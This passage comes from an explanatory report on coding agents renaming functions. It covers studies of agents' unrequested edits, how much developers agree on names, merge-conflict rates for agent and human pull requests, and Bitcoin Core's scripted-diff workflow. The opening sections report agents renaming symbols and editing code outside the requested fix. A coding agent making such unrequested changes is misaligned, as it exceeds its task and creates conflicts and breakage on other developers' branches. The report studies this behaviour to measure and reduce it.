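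This method will usually miss an unrequested cross-file rename. Suppose an agent fixes a bug in the billing program and also renames `get_data` to `load_invoice`. Undoing the block in store.py restores the old declaration, but remind.py still imports `load_invoice`, so the program fails and the block counts as needed. Undoing the import in remind.py breaks the program too. As long as the tests run the affected code, every part of the rename looks necessary because the other parts still use the new name. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that undoing blocks one at a time can mislead when edits depend on each other. Their 11% can include a variable renamed within one block, but it is almost no evidence of how often agents rename a function across several files.

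The same study also found that 2,607 (18%) of the 14,591 blocks of code that agents changed were outside every function that the developer's own fix had touched. This bears more directly on other people's branches, because each of these edits could conflict with work that the developer's fix would have left alone. Some of the edits may have been good alternatives, though, and Goel and colleagues don't separate renames from other changes.

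The closest thing to a count of unwanted renames comes from a test in which the agent was asked to rename things. *Propagating Developer Intent through Agentic Coordinated Refactoring* (Bellur, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where renaming one symbol calls for renaming others to match. In Apache Flink, a large Java project, a developer had replaced the idea of a "join hint" with a "query hint", which meant renaming 24 symbols and updating 280 places in 39 files. Bellur and colleagues gave Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of these renames as an example and asked it to continue. It renamed six of the 24 symbols and reached four of the 39 files.

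In a further test on ten other cases from Flink, Claude Code had proper rename tools. It made an average of 27% of the renames it was supposed to make, and only 21% of the renames it did make were in that set. Ten cases from one project are few, and a developer might have welcomed some of the extra renames. But the result shows that an agent can still fail to identify which symbols to rename, even with a tool that updates references correctly.

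### Stated purpose and measured effect

Horikawa and colleagues used a language model to sort the labelled commits by purpose. Excluding bug fixes, 52.5% of the commits were meant to improve maintainability and 28.1% to improve readability. The corresponding shares for human refactoring were 11.7% and 25.7%, but those came from an older survey of developers at Microsoft, and people explaining their own motives may give different reasons from a model reading commit messages. The distinction between the two categories was also unclear. When the model and human judges disagreed, maintainability was often a catch-all and was commonly confused with readability.

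The researchers also measured the code before and after each labelled commit. The median change in the number of known design problems was zero. Refactorings that changed both a method's interface and its contents shortened classes by a median of about 15 lines, while renames had almost no effect on any measure.

A zero is expected for a rename, because changing `get_data` to `load_invoice` adds no lines, removes no branches and leaves every class connected to the same other classes. Horikawa and colleagues point out that their measures can't capture clearer naming, so the zero doesn't show whether a new name is helpful or pointless. The merge rate doesn't show this either. Projects merged 86.9% of the agents' pull requests, but a reviewer may accept a useful bug fix without caring about the rename that comes with it.

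### Is "unclear" a reliable judgement?

Someone has to judge the names directly to find out whether a new one is better. An agent often justifies a rename by calling the old name unclear, and it can reach that verdict just by thinking of a name that seems more natural. *How Developers Choose Names* (Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues, 2021) shows why this is a poor test of clarity.

They described programming situations to 234 students and professional developers and asked them to name the variables, constants and functions involved. The wording of a description influences the answers, so many participants, who spoke Hebrew and English, read it in Hebrew and gave their names in English. The researchers then estimated the chance that two developers would choose the same name. If a fraction *p*₁ of participants chose one name, *p*₂ another, and so on, the chance is

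*p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + …

Suppose ten people name the function in store.py. Four choose `load_invoice`, two choose `fetch_invoice`, and the other four each choose a different name. At those rates, the chance that two people choose the same name is 0.4² + 0.2² + 4 × 0.1², or 24%.

The real answers agreed far less. Across 47 sets of answers, the median chance that two people chose the same name was 6.9%, with a range from 2.5% to 64.6%. The highest figure was for a data structure representing a maze, which most people called some version of "maze". At the other end, 41 people gave 40 different names to a function that checks whether a customer has any card benefits left.

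Even these low figures are somewhat too high, because the formula counts every answer as matching itself, which matters when there are few answers. For the 41 people it gives 2.6%, although only one of the 820 possible pairs chose the same name. Later experiments found similar medians of 4.9% in *Using Non-Verbal Expressions as a Tool in Naming Research* (2021) and 6.0% in *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (2024).

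A developer reading a colleague's function would normally have named it something else, and this would be true of nearly any name the colleague chose. An agent that renamed things for this reason would never run out of things to rename, and another agent or person could object to the new names just as easily. The low agreement also makes conflicts like David's more likely, because two people who both dislike `get_data` will usually replace it with different names.

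Whether other people understand a name is a better test, and Feitelson and colleagues found much more agreement on meaning. For most names that somebody else had chosen, nearly all participants gave the same meaning. For example, 98 out of 100 said that `arrangeFilesByName` sorts a list of files.

Participants agreed less on details that a programmer needs to get right. Everyone connected `pay(hours, rate)` with wages, but 49 people thought it calculates the amount and 36 thought it transfers the money. For `resize(factor)`, applied to an image, 60% of participants multiplied the width by the factor, while 22% set the width equal to it. To judge whether a name is unclear, an agent could identify what a caller would wrongly assume from it. This is harder than suggesting an alternative, but it gives a reviewer something to check.

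People's opinions about names also reflect more than taste. In a second experiment, Feitelson and colleagues taught new participants to choose a name in three steps: decide which concepts it should include, choose a word for each, and put the words together. Two independent judges preferred the resulting names to the earlier ones by a ratio of two to one. By that method, `get_data` falls short because it leaves out the invoice, which is a more specific complaint than "unclear" and one that anyone can confirm by reading the function.

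### When a new name helps readers

Experiments on reading code support some renames much better than others. Peruma and colleagues summarise an experiment by Hofmeister and colleagues in which developers understood code 19% faster on average when names were whole words rather than letters or abbreviations. They also describe a study in which Lawrie and colleagues asked more than 100 programmers to explain twelve functions. Whole words gave the best results, but in some cases words and abbreviations did not differ statistically. Feitelson and colleagues mention another experiment in which full names did not help novices find and fix faults.

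According to Feitelson and colleagues, Avidan and Feitelson found in earlier work that misleading names are worse than meaningless ones, such as consecutive letters, because they can lead readers into mistakes. For example, if a function called `get_data` also marked an invoice as paid, a reader might trust the name and never look inside, whereas she would know to look inside a function called `a`.

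These results are fairly good grounds for replacing a name that is false and reasonable grounds for spelling out a single-letter name, but they offer little support for replacing one accurate phrase with another. `get_data` and `load_invoice` both consist of whole words, so the 19% does not apply to renaming one to the other. `load_invoice` is more specific and probably helps, but these experiments didn't measure by how much.

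Human developers usually have a more particular reason than general clarity. In Peruma, Mkaouer and colleagues (2021), *Contextualizing Rename Decisions using Refactorings, Commit Messages, and Data Types*, the usual trigger for a rename is a developer noticing that a name doesn't match what the code does. The earlier paper by Peruma and colleagues gives examples with the developers' own explanations:

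| Old name | New name | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `setDisableBinLogCache` | `setEnableReplicationCache` | the default behaviour had changed |
| `Key` | `EntityKey` | the developer was preparing to add specialised caches |
| `TestProxyController` | `ProxyControllerTest` | the old name broke the project's naming standard |
| `inactivate` | `deactivate` | the developer wanted proper English |

An agent could find the first and third reasons in the code or a style guide. The second depended on a plan the developer had not yet carried out, so an agent reading the code would have had no reason to prefer `EntityKey`. Similarly, a name that looks too general may be general on purpose, because the team is about to use the function for receipts as well as invoices.

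Peruma and colleagues classified about 380,000 renames by comparing the words in the old and new names. The meaning changed in 92% of them, most often by becoming narrower, as it would if `get_data` became `load_invoice`. Relatively few renames only swapped a word for a synonym or expanded an abbreviation. They warn that a new name may be worse than the old one, and that no formal method exists for telling when it is. Some renames in their data were later reversed.

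### Names suggested by a language model

Bellur and colleagues also tested their own tool, CoRenameAgent, with 20 developers for a week. The developers accepted 91% of its suggestions and applied 1,306 renames. They estimated that the tool saved them an average of 30 minutes per session.

This is good evidence that a language model can extend a renaming pattern, but it doesn't test whether a model can recognize a bad name, because the developer always made the first rename. The tool then worked out the pattern, suggested matching changes and asked for approval. When a developer rejected a suggestion, the tool narrowed the pattern. In the Flink example, the project's developer had kept `getAllJoinHints` under its old name, so rejecting that change would lead the tool to exclude public methods. When Bellur and colleagues removed this feedback in a separate test, the share of correct suggestions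 fell to about a quarter of its former level.

A direct test of whether the new names are better would let an agent choose which names to change and propose replacements without a human example. Researchers could then give people who had not seen the change either the old or the new version of the code, and compare their speed and mistakes. Accepted suggestions are a weaker measure, because a developer may approve a name that is only as good as the old one.

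### The cost to people who know the old name

Even that test would leave out one drawback of renaming. Participants in a comprehension experiment normally read code they have never seen, so neither name is familiar to them. The people who maintain the billing program have typed `get_data` for years and know what it does, even though the name is vague. After the rename, they have to learn that `load_invoice` is the same function.

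The old name also remains in places that the rename doesn't reach. Last year's error reports, chat messages and commit descriptions still mention `get_data`, so a search for `load_invoice` won't find them. One developer surveyed by Bellur and colleagues relied on memory during a rename and "left a few places where the old naming was still used".

How much all this costs is unclear, but a simple calculation shows which quantities matter. Suppose *n* people know the old name and each loses *c* seconds adjusting to the new one, while each later reading by a newcomer takes *s* seconds less. The rename pays for itself after

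*n* × *c* / *s*

readings. If eight people lose five minutes each and a newcomer saves ten seconds per reading, the break-even point is 240 readings. A central function in a growing team might reach that in a few months, whereas a helper function that three people maintain might never reach it. These numbers are only illustrative, and they leave out the time that people spend repairing their open branches. The saving per reading also shrinks, because a newcomer who has looked inside `get_data` a few times no longer needs the name to explain it.

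An agent that keeps no memory between sessions always reads the code as a newcomer. It may be right that `get_data` is hard to understand at first sight, but it never gets used to the name, and it can't tell from the code how many people know the name well.

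## How often do renames and agents' pull requests run into merge conflicts?

No published study appears to count the merge conflicts that agents' renames cause. Some researchers have measured how often refactoring turns up in conflicts between human developers' branches, and others have measured how often agents' pull requests of any kind conflict.

### Refactoring in people's merge conflicts

Mahmoudi and colleagues took 2,924 open-source Java projects and replayed the merges in each project's history, 729,060 in total. Git reported a conflict in 8.8% of them. The researchers concentrated on the 36,988 merges that had a conflict in at least one Java file, and examined every block of conflicting lines, which they call a conflicting region. For each region, they:

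1. found the commits on either branch that had changed those lines since the common ancestor
2. ran RefactoringMiner on each of these commits, using a version that recognised 15 kinds of refactoring
3. called a refactoring "involved" if its lines overlapped with the commit's change to the region by at least one line.

They found that refactorings were involved in 22% of the conflicting merges and 11% of the conflicting regions. The first figure is higher because a merge can have many conflicting regions and is counted if at least one of them involves a refactoring.

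Conflicting regions that involved a refactoring had a median size of 12 lines, compared with 7 for the rest. Mahmoudi and colleagues treat size as a sign of difficulty, and developers' opinions support this as a general rule. But size may be a poor guide for renames. David has conflicts in 25 files, yet changing one name on his branch resolves most of them.

The researchers also compared how common each kind of refactoring was in conflicts with how common it was overall. They measured the difference with an effect size, where 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium.

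| Refactoring | In conflicts, compared with overall | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Extract Method (turning part of a method into a new one) | more common | 0.12 |
| Rename Class | less common | 0.20 |
| Rename Method | less common | 0.23 |
| Move Class | less common | 0.32 |

Mahmoudi and colleagues suggest that Move Class is involved in relatively few conflicts because a public Java class has its own file, and Git can detect a moved file. They don't explain the result for renames, which seems to contradict the warning that renaming a method causes conflicts everywhere.

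### What the study could not see

The result is much weaker than it looks because, for each renamed method, Mahmoudi and colleagues recorded the lines of the method itself before and after the change, but not the calls to it in other files. In their example, the recorded lines run from 90 to 98, so they seem to include the method's body.

Suppose the billing program were written in Java and included in this study. The rename of `get_data` changes 61 lines, but the researchers would have linked it only to conflicts at the function in store.py. Anna's conflict over a call in remind.py wouldn't have counted as involving the rename, and neither would Ben's. Of the 25 files in which David has conflicts, only store.py would have counted.

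This gap also distorts the comparison between kinds of refactoring. Mahmoudi and colleagues estimated how common each kind was overall by counting every refactoring in the commits that had touched a conflicting region. The commit that renamed `get_data` touched Anna's region, so the rename would have counted toward the overall total but not the total for conflicts, because the function is in a different file. Each conflict like this makes method renames look safer than they are, so the study's method may have produced some or all of the difference.

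The count can also be too high. If a developer renames a method and rewrites its body in the same commit, a conflict over the body counts as involving the rename even if the rename didn't contribute to it. Developers often mix refactoring with other edits, so Mahmoudi and colleagues avoid saying that a refactoring involved in a conflict caused it.

The 22% is the share of conflicting merges that involve refactoring, but someone planning a rename needs to know the share of renames that lead to a conflict. Renames might turn up in few conflicts only because they are rare, and each one could still be risky. The study also leaves out clean merges that produce broken code, like Chloe's, and renamed fields, variables and parameters, which RefactoringMiner couldn't detect at the time.

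People's branches seem to conflict relatively rarely at the renamed method itself, but the study gives almost no information about conflicts at the method's callers.

### Conflicts over method calls

In a smaller study, *Causes of Merge Conflicts*, Mahmood, Chagama and colleagues (2020) looked at what the conflicting lines contained. They replayed merges from Elasticsearch, a search engine with about 680,000 lines of Java, and set aside conflicts that a merge tool that uses some of Java's syntax could resolve, which left 534. They drew 40 of these at random and spent about a day on each, reading the code, the commit messages and sometimes the discussion to find out why each side had made its change.

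In 25 of the 40 conflicts, both branches had changed a method call or the creation of an object. For example, one branch might add an argument to a call while the other changes the value of an existing argument. This group also includes cases where one branch renames a variable and the other changes its type.

Cross-file renames also mostly edit method calls, so the Elasticsearch result suggests that Mahmoudi and colleagues' method missed an important place. The result doesn't show that renames cause many conflicts there, because most of the categories in this group concern arguments. The sample is also small, and with 25 out of 40, the true share among the 534 conflicts could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 76%.

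Mahmood and colleagues found that refactoring was among the most common purposes of the changes, along with adding and improving features. They counted related conflicts in several places as one. For a rename, this is arguably fairer than counting each conflicting region separately, since David's problem comes from a single disagreement about a name.

Before the main study, the researchers had groups of students merge 16 features from separate copies of Elasticsearch into the main version. The students found merge conflicts the hardest part. When the researchers replayed eight of the conflicting merges, they found that surprisingly minor changes had often caused the conflicts. A rename would count as a minor change, but the researchers don't say how many of these changes were renames.

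*An empirical study of the relationship between refactorings and merge conflicts* (Oliveira, Mongiovi and Souto, 2023) covers 50 JavaScript projects. It found a moderate correlation between the number of refactorings in a file and the number of conflicts. The type of refactoring most strongly associated with conflicting merges was "Internal Move", not a rename. This correlation could arise even if refactoring caused no conflicts, because a file that many people work on will have more of both.

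### Agents' pull requests that never merged

The largest study of conflicts in agents' work, *AGENTICFLICT*, covers pull requests of every kind. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) drew on AIDev, the collection that Horikawa and colleagues also used, and kept only pull requests that were still open or had been closed without merging. They ran a trial merge of each one with its target branch. If the pull request was closed, they used the target branch as it stood at that time.

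Of the 107,026 pull requests that could be processed, 27.67% had a textual conflict. Half of those had conflicts in at most two files, but a minority had very large conflicts, which raised the average to 4.4 files and about 540 conflicting lines.

The 27.67% figure covers only unmerged pull requests, so it isn't the conflict rate for all agents' work. Ogenrwot and Businge excluded merged pull requests because Git keeps no record of conflicts that someone resolved before the merge. Unmerged pull requests probably conflict more often than merged ones, because a conflict can be the reason nobody merged a pull request, and an abandoned pull request falls further behind as other people change the shared code. AIDev's pull requests date from before August 2025, and Ogenrwot and Businge downloaded the collection in January 2026, so any still open had been waiting for at least five months.

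Accepted pull requests often have very little time to develop merge conflicts. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 567 pull requests made with Claude Code. Half of the accepted ones merged within about an hour and a quarter.

The conflict rate depends heavily on which pull requests are sampled. About 15% of the pull requests in AIDev were in the unmerged group. If 27.67% of that group had conflicts, the conflicting ones make up roughly 4% of all the agents' pull requests. The share that ever had a conflict must be higher, because some merged pull requests will have had conflicts that somebody fixed, but nobody knows how much higher.

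The rate also varied between agents, from about 15% for Copilot to about 32% for Codex, which produced more than two thirds of the sample. The difference may reflect how people use each agent as much as the code it writes. For example, a developer who starts many Codex tasks at once and merges only the best results would leave behind many outdated pull requests.

### The size of a change

Ogenrwot and Businge also sorted the pull requests into ten groups by churn.

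| Median churn of the group | Share with a conflict |
|---|---|
| 2 lines | 9.9% |
| 25 lines | nearly 30% |
| 46 to 185 lines | 32% to 33% |
| more than 185 lines | slightly lower |

Going by this table, the first version of the `get_data` rename, which had a churn of 12, would have a 10% to 30% risk of a merge conflict. With 61 changed lines, the churn is 122 and the risk would be about a third.

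But churn doesn't show where the changed lines are. An agent that adds a new file of 122 lines has the same churn as the large rename, but it touches no existing lines, so it can hardly conflict with anyone's work. Rewriting one block of 61 lines also produces the same churn, but exposes 63 lines to conflicts, compared with about 183 for the rename's scattered lines. A rename should therefore be riskier than most changes with the same churn if other people are working on the files it edits.

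In the table, pull requests with 185 lines of churn conflict hardly more often than those with 46, so size alone explains little above 46 lines. Small pull requests may conflict less often partly because of the kind of change they make. A two-line pull request might correct a spelling mistake in a document that nobody else is editing, whereas a two-line rename changes code that at least one other line depends on.

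### Two agents working at the same time

Xu and colleagues tested agents' pull requests against each other. They used the part of AIDev that covers more popular projects, which contains 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects. About 79% of these were open at the same time as another agent-written pull request in the same project, whether from the same agent or a different one.

The researchers chose one overlapping pair from each of 747 projects and were able to run trial merges on 716 of the pairs.

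| Pair | Pairs tested | With a conflict | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| both by the same agent | 601 | 19.8% | 16.8% to 23.2% |
| by different agents | 115 | 41.7% | 33.1% to 50.9% |

Ten projects accounted for 91.4% of all overlapping pairs, so taking one pair per project keeps a few very busy projects from dominating the result. The 19.8% therefore describes a pair from a typical project, and the rate in the busiest projects could be quite different. If the same rate held for every pair in a project, a team with six open pull requests from the same agent would have 15 pairs, and about three would conflict.

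The gap between the two rows doesn't show that mixing agents causes conflicts. Pairs by different agents made up only 0.5% of all overlapping pairs, and the projects that had them may be unusual. The gap may exist because some developers gave the same task to two agents to compare the results. The two pull requests would then edit the same code, but the developer wouldn't have planned to merge both. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) found that 2.9% of the rejected agent pull requests it examined were experiments with an agent or tool.

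Just under 58% of the conflicts Git reported were over the contents of a file, where a renamed function would normally show up. In most of the others, one pull request deleted a file that the other had edited, or both created a file with the same name. Xu and colleagues didn't examine what the conflicting edits were for, so their results can't show how many involved renames.

### Do agents' changes conflict more often than people's?

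The studies of human developers report lower conflict rates than Ogenrwot and Businge do, though one comes closer. *An empirical investigation into merge conflicts and their effect on software quality* (Brindescu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2019) reports that almost one in five merges across 143 open-source projects conflicted.

| Study | What the researchers merged | Share with a conflict |
|---|---|---|
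| Oliveira and colleagues | past merges in 50 JavaScript projects | 8.5% |
| Mahmoudi and colleagues | past merges in 2,924 Java projects | 8.8% |
| Mahmood and colleagues | past merges in Elasticsearch | 8.8% |
| Brindescu and colleagues | past merges in 143 projects | almost 20% |
| Xu and colleagues | two open pull requests by the same agent | 19.8% |
| Ogenrwot and Businge | agents' unmerged pull requests with their target branch | 27.7% |

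We can't tell from these figures whether agents' pull requests run into conflicts more often than people's, because the human studies count merges that somebody completed, while Ogenrwot and Businge count pull requests that nobody had merged. A study of people's abandoned pull requests might well find a similar rate. Ogenrwot and Businge say they plan to collect human pull requests from the same projects.

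The conflict rates for human developers also leave out rebased branches, because researchers find past merges through merge commits and rebasing doesn't create one. Elasticsearch developers mostly rebased, so the 2,965 merges in that study were only some of the times they combined their work.

Brindescu and colleagues also found that developers had to think about the program's logic to resolve about three quarters of the conflicts. A rename conflict like Ben's would probably fall in the remaining quarter, since he only needs to know which name is current. Their finding that code in a conflict was twice as likely to have a bug may not apply to such simple conflicts.

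### Conflicts as a reason for rejection

Reviewers rarely give a merge conflict as their reason for rejecting an agent's pull request. In Watanabe and colleagues' sample of 567 agent pull requests, 92 failed to merge, and a conflict was the stated reason for one of those 92 (1.1%). Its author gave up after failing to resolve extensive conflicts.

Nakashima and colleagues repeated the analysis with 109 rejected pull requests from each of five agents and 109 from people. Conflicts were the reason for four of the agents' 545 rejections (0.7%) and one of the people's 109 (0.9%). These counts are too small to show whether the rates differ.

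These low rates are compatible with the 27.67% in *AGENTICFLICT*, because Ogenrwot and Businge recorded whether a pull request had a conflict, while Watanabe and colleagues recorded why someone rejected it. People may have lost interest in many of the unmerged pull requests before conflicts arose.

The rejection figures are also likely to be too low. Watanabe and colleagues counted only conflicts that took considerable manual work beyond a simple rebase. They found no explanation for 64.1% of the rejections, and Nakashima and colleagues found none for 69.0% of the agents' rejections. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, 2026) found no observable reason for 33.1% of the rejections in a separate sample of 353 rejected pull requests.

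The stated reason for rejecting a pull request can leave out a merge conflict. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) includes a case where a reviewer told Copilot to fix its merge conflicts or close the pull request. If an agent doesn't respond to such a request, the pull request may be categorized as "inactive". Devin, another coding agent, can close its own pull requests after a week without activity, and inactivity was the reason for 32.1% of its rejections in Nakashima and colleagues' sample.

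### Clean merges that break the program

None of the trial merges described above would catch a failure like the one in Chloe's final notices, because the researchers didn't compile or test the merged code. Merge queues provide better evidence of such failures. A merge queue is a service that tests approved pull requests together with the current shared code before merging them, so it can find changes that work separately but fail in combination.

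*State of Merge Queues 2026* (Danjou, 2026) covers about 153,000 merges by 160 teams over 90 days and measures how often a pull request was part of a batch that failed its tests. Danjou is the chief executive of Mergify, which sells a merge queue, so the company benefits if readers conclude that they need one.

| Pull requests | Share in a failed batch |
|---|---|
| teams of 2 to 5 developers | 0.8% |
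| teams of 6 to 15 | 1.0% |
| teams of 16 to 40 | 2.5% |
| teams of more than 40 | 12.5% |
| with signs of AI assistance | 1.9% |
| without signs of AI assistance | 4.4% |

The AI-assisted pull requests had the lower rate overall, even though they were larger on average (137 changed lines compared with 84). They also had the lower rate in 21 of the 27 projects where the rates differed. This is some evidence against the idea that AI-written code breaks shared projects more often.

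This evidence says little about renames by agents. Danjou says only a few hundred of the merges were pull requests written entirely by an agent. He identified AI assistance from the signatures that some tools leave in commits, mostly Claude Code's, so the group without signs of AI contains an unknown amount of AI-written code. A pull request in a failed batch also may not have caused the failure, because one bad change fails the whole batch. In Chloe's case, the queue would attribute the failure to whichever of the two pull requests came second, which could be hers instead of the agent's.

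Larger teams have more open branches at any time, so someone is more likely to be adding a call to a function while someone else renames it. Danjou's figures are consistent with this, although they cover every kind of failure and don't report renames separately.

### The conflicts that nobody has counted

Even a complete record of agents' own conflicts would miss many of the conflicts that a rename causes, because they often occur on other people's branches. Suppose the agent's rename of `get_data` merges into `main` within an hour, without conflicts. Ogenrwot and Businge would leave it out because it merged. Anna, Ben, David and Farid then have conflicts, but people wrote their branches, so those conflicts don't appear in the agent data either. Xu and colleagues would have included such a conflict only if both pull requests had come from agents.

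Existing data should provide some of the missing evidence. For each conflicting region, Ogenrwot and Businge published the file, the line numbers and a short preview of both sides. Researchers could run RefactoringMiner on the Java pull requests, list the renamed methods, and find the regions with an old name on one side and the new name on the other. That would give a first count of textual conflicts at references, which Mahmoudi and colleagues couldn't see.

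To measure the effect on other people, researchers would have to start from renames that did merge. For each one, they could find the branches open at the time, trial-merge each branch with the shared code from just before and just after the rename, and count the conflicts that appear only after the rename. Compiling and testing both merged versions would also reveal failures like Chloe's. Repeating the procedure for renames by people would show whether it matters that an agent did the renaming.

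## How do human teams rename a symbol everywhere at once?

Contributors to Bitcoin Core, the most widely used software for running the Bitcoin network, regularly make wide renames while other people have open branches. So do developers of the Linux kernel, the central part of the Linux operating system. Both groups have habits that reduce the damage, and each habit affects who deals with the remaining problems: whoever makes the rename, the reviewers or the owners of the other branches.

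### A commit that contains its own script

When a short shell script can carry out a change, Bitcoin Core's contributors put the script in the commit message. Bitcoin Core's *Developer Notes* call this a scripted diff. In the billing program, the message for the rename could be:

```
scripted-diff: Rename get_data to load_invoice

The old name does not show what the function fetches.

-BEGIN VERIFY SCRIPT-
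git grep -lw get_data -- '*.py' | xargs sed -i 's/\bget_data\b/load_invoice/g'
-END VERIFY SCRIPT-
```

The commit's title starts with `scripted-diff:`, and two marker lines enclose the script. `git grep` lists the Python files that contain `get_data` as a whole word, and `sed` replaces the word in each file. The commit also contains the edited files, so people who merge it don't need to run the script.

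An automated check runs the script on the version just before the commit and compares the result with the files in the commit. If even one line differs, the check fails. If the author had also changed a payment term among the 61 renamed lines, the comparison would reveal it, because the script doesn't produce that change.

Scripted diffs mainly save effort in review. In *scripted-diff: structural risk in the eval-based verifier* (2026), the contributor furszy writes that people checking a 200-line mechanical change by eye are tired by about line 40 and start to accept patterns and skip lines. With a scripted diff, they can concentrate on the script and then check the changed lines more lightly. The author has to do some extra work to write a script that reproduces the commit exactly.

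Contributors had introduced the check by May 2017. A few months later, jnewbery wrote its first documentation in *[docs] document scripted-diff* (2017), after recommending scripted diffs to authors and having no page to send them to.

By May 2026, Bitcoin Core's history contained 394 scripted diffs. By furszy's count, about 73% renamed symbols, and 335 used `sed`. The project therefore makes most of its scripted renames by replacing text, without a language server. This is less risky in C++, the project's main language, than in Python, because the compiler reports most of the references a script misses. The contributing guide also requires every commit to build and pass its tests.

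### Running the script again after a conflict

A wide rename may wait days or weeks for review while other people's changes go into `main`. Suppose Anna's and Chloe's branches merge during that time. Anna has added a conversion to the call in remind.py, and Chloe has added her function for final notices, so the file on `main` now looks like this:

```
from store import get_data

def reminder(invoice_id):
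    invoice = get_data(int(invoice_id))
    return f"Please pay {invoice['amount']}"

def final_notice(invoice_id):
    invoice = get_data(invoice_id)
    return f"Last reminder: {invoice['amount']}"
```

The developer doing the rename now rebases it onto the new `main`. Git reports a conflict at Anna's line but not at Chloe's call, so resolving only the reported conflict would leave `final_notice` broken.

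With a scripted diff, the author can ignore Git's attempt and run the script on the new `main`:

```
git rebase main            (stops at the conflict)
git reset --hard           (discards Git's attempt)
git grep -lw get_data -- '*.py' | xargs sed -i 's/\bget_data\b/load_invoice/g'
git add -u
git rebase --continue
```

The script replaces the name in all three places where it occurs in this file:

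```
from store import load_invoice

def reminder(invoice_id):
    invoice = load_invoice(int(invoice_id))
    return f"Please pay {invoice['amount']}"

def final_notice(invoice_id):
    invoice = load_invoice(invoice_id)
    return f"Last reminder: {invoice['amount']}"
```

Anna's conversion is still there, and Chloe's call has the new name.

These steps follow a real case that laanwj described in *doc: Add some better examples for scripted diff* (2019). The commit renamed a logging category from `BCLog::DB` to `BCLog::WALLETDB`, and Git stopped at a conflict in one file. laanwj discarded the attempt and pasted the script into the terminal, where it updated four files. laanwj called this "pretty much an alternative merge strategy" because it can't produce merge conflicts and catches new uses of the old name that Git would miss.

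Somebody still has to review the result, because the script also renames the `get_data` method of a weather feed that a colleague has meanwhile added. The *Developer Notes* therefore recommend replacing text only in the directories where the author expects to find the name, which makes accidental changes less likely in a later run. The script also doesn't prevent Hugo's duplicate `load_invoice`.

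If a rename has not merged yet, this method leaves the repair to the rename's author, who knows the change best. Bitcoin Core's contributing guide also encourages reviewers to sign off again after a rebase, so they do part of the work.

### Using the script on someone else's branch

Once the rename is on `main`, the owners of other branches have to resolve the remaining conflicts. If Anna's branch is still open, she can use the script too, but running it on her branch and then merging `main` won't avoid the conflict. Her line would be `load_invoice(int(invoice_id))`, the line on `main` would be `load_invoice(invoice_id)`, and both would differ from the common ancestor.

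Bringing in the rename as a step of its own solves this:

1. Anna merges the last version of `main` from before the rename. Her conversion causes no conflict, because nobody else has changed that line yet.
2. She runs the script on her branch and commits the result. Her own line and any new calls she has written now use `load_invoice`.
3. She merges the rename commit with `git merge -s ours`, which tells Git to record the merge but keep her files exactly as they are.
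4. She merges the rest of `main` as usual.

Unlike the `-Xours` option described earlier, the `-s ours` option in the third step discards all of the other side's changes, even those that don't conflict. This is safe here only because Anna's branch already contains all the changes from the rename commit.

If the agent had fixed a bug in the same commit, Anna would have thrown the fix away without any warning. This is a strong reason to give a rename its own commit. Some teams squash each pull request into a single commit when they merge it, so for them a rename needs its own pull request.

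Bitcoin Core contributors would have to adapt the procedure, because the project asks them to rebase their branches and keeps code changes out of merge commits. Fixing the line by hand is quicker for a branch with one small conflict. The procedure is more useful to someone like David, who has edited many of the affected files, or to a team that has just renamed a symbol with 600 references.

### Scripts that stop working

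In March 2024, Sjors reran all 313 scripted diffs in Bitcoin Core's history. *Historical scripted-diff failures (trivial)* (2024) reports that all but six passed on Ubuntu.

| Problem | Commits |
|---|---|
| a mistake in the format of the title or message | 3 |
| the script looked for a file that didn't exist | 1 |
| `sed` complained that it had no files to edit, but the result was correct | 1 |
| the script used a formatting tool that had probably changed since | 1 |

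Sjors didn't consider any of the six a real problem. A few other scripts passed on Ubuntu but failed on a Mac, where a search command returned nothing. So a correct script can still depend on the computer that runs it. This matters more to a branch owner who wants to use the script than to the reviewers who approved it years ago.

The whole-word search in the billing script prevents the mistake that caused the `sed` complaint. According to hodlinator in *lint: Require scripted-diff script to succeed* (2026), the scripted-diff script first added `total_` to the front of `unspendables_unclaimed_rewards`, then tried to make the same change inside `m_unspendables_unclaimed_rewards`. The first replacement wasn't limited to whole words, so it had apparently already changed the longer name, and the second had no match. The result was right only because the script's author wanted both changes.

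The check let such errors through because it compared only the files and ignored whether the script had failed. In June 2026, hodlinator made the check reject scripts that end in an error. Another contributor, maflcko, pointed out that it would still miss an error in an earlier command and wrote a further fix. An ignored error may do no harm at commit time, when the files match, but if somebody reruns the script on a newer `main`, a failed command could leave half the rename undone.

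### Is it enough to read the script?

The check also raises a security question, because it runs whatever commands the commit message contains. In May 2026, furszy warned that a malicious author could write a script that looks like an ordinary rename but does something else as well. Comparing the files wouldn't reveal this, because it shows only that the script produces the commit. furszy proposed replacing shell scripts with a few fixed operations that can't run other programs. The billing rename would then be a single instruction:

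```
RENAME word get_data load_invoice **/*.py
```

Other contributors agreed that the check should reject unusual characters, but several doubted that scripted diffs were especially dangerous. maflcko argued that running anything from an unreviewed pull request is unsafe, since its tests and build files can run commands too. The fixed operations would also have left out some of the changes that contributors script, such as multi-line replacements.

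Other large projects use more specialised tools, according to furszy. The kernel's developers use Coccinelle, which has no operation for running arbitrary commands. The compiler project LLVM and Chromium, the browser project behind Google Chrome, use clang-rename. It parses C++ code, so it can distinguish between two functions with the same name. furszy estimated that clang-rename could have handled about 74% of Bitcoin Core's past scripted diffs. The rest included file moves and changes to code in other languages.

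Contributors to the discussion also disagreed about how people review scripted diffs. furszy believed that reviewers rarely read all the changed lines. Three others hoped this was wrong, and one of them, stickies-v, said that a consistent change can still be wrong. A script may replace too much or too little, or make a comment false. Suppose store.py contains the comment "we still call this get_data because the old website did". After the rename, it reads "we still call this load_invoice because the old website did", which is false, but the automated check passes.

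l0rinc described a stricter habit: recreating the change independently and comparing it with the author's version. For a simple refactoring, l0rinc sometimes also compares the compiled programs to confirm that the rename hasn't changed anything. That is more work than reading a script, but it doesn't rely on the reviewer noticing an error among hundreds of similar lines.

### Renames the project turns away

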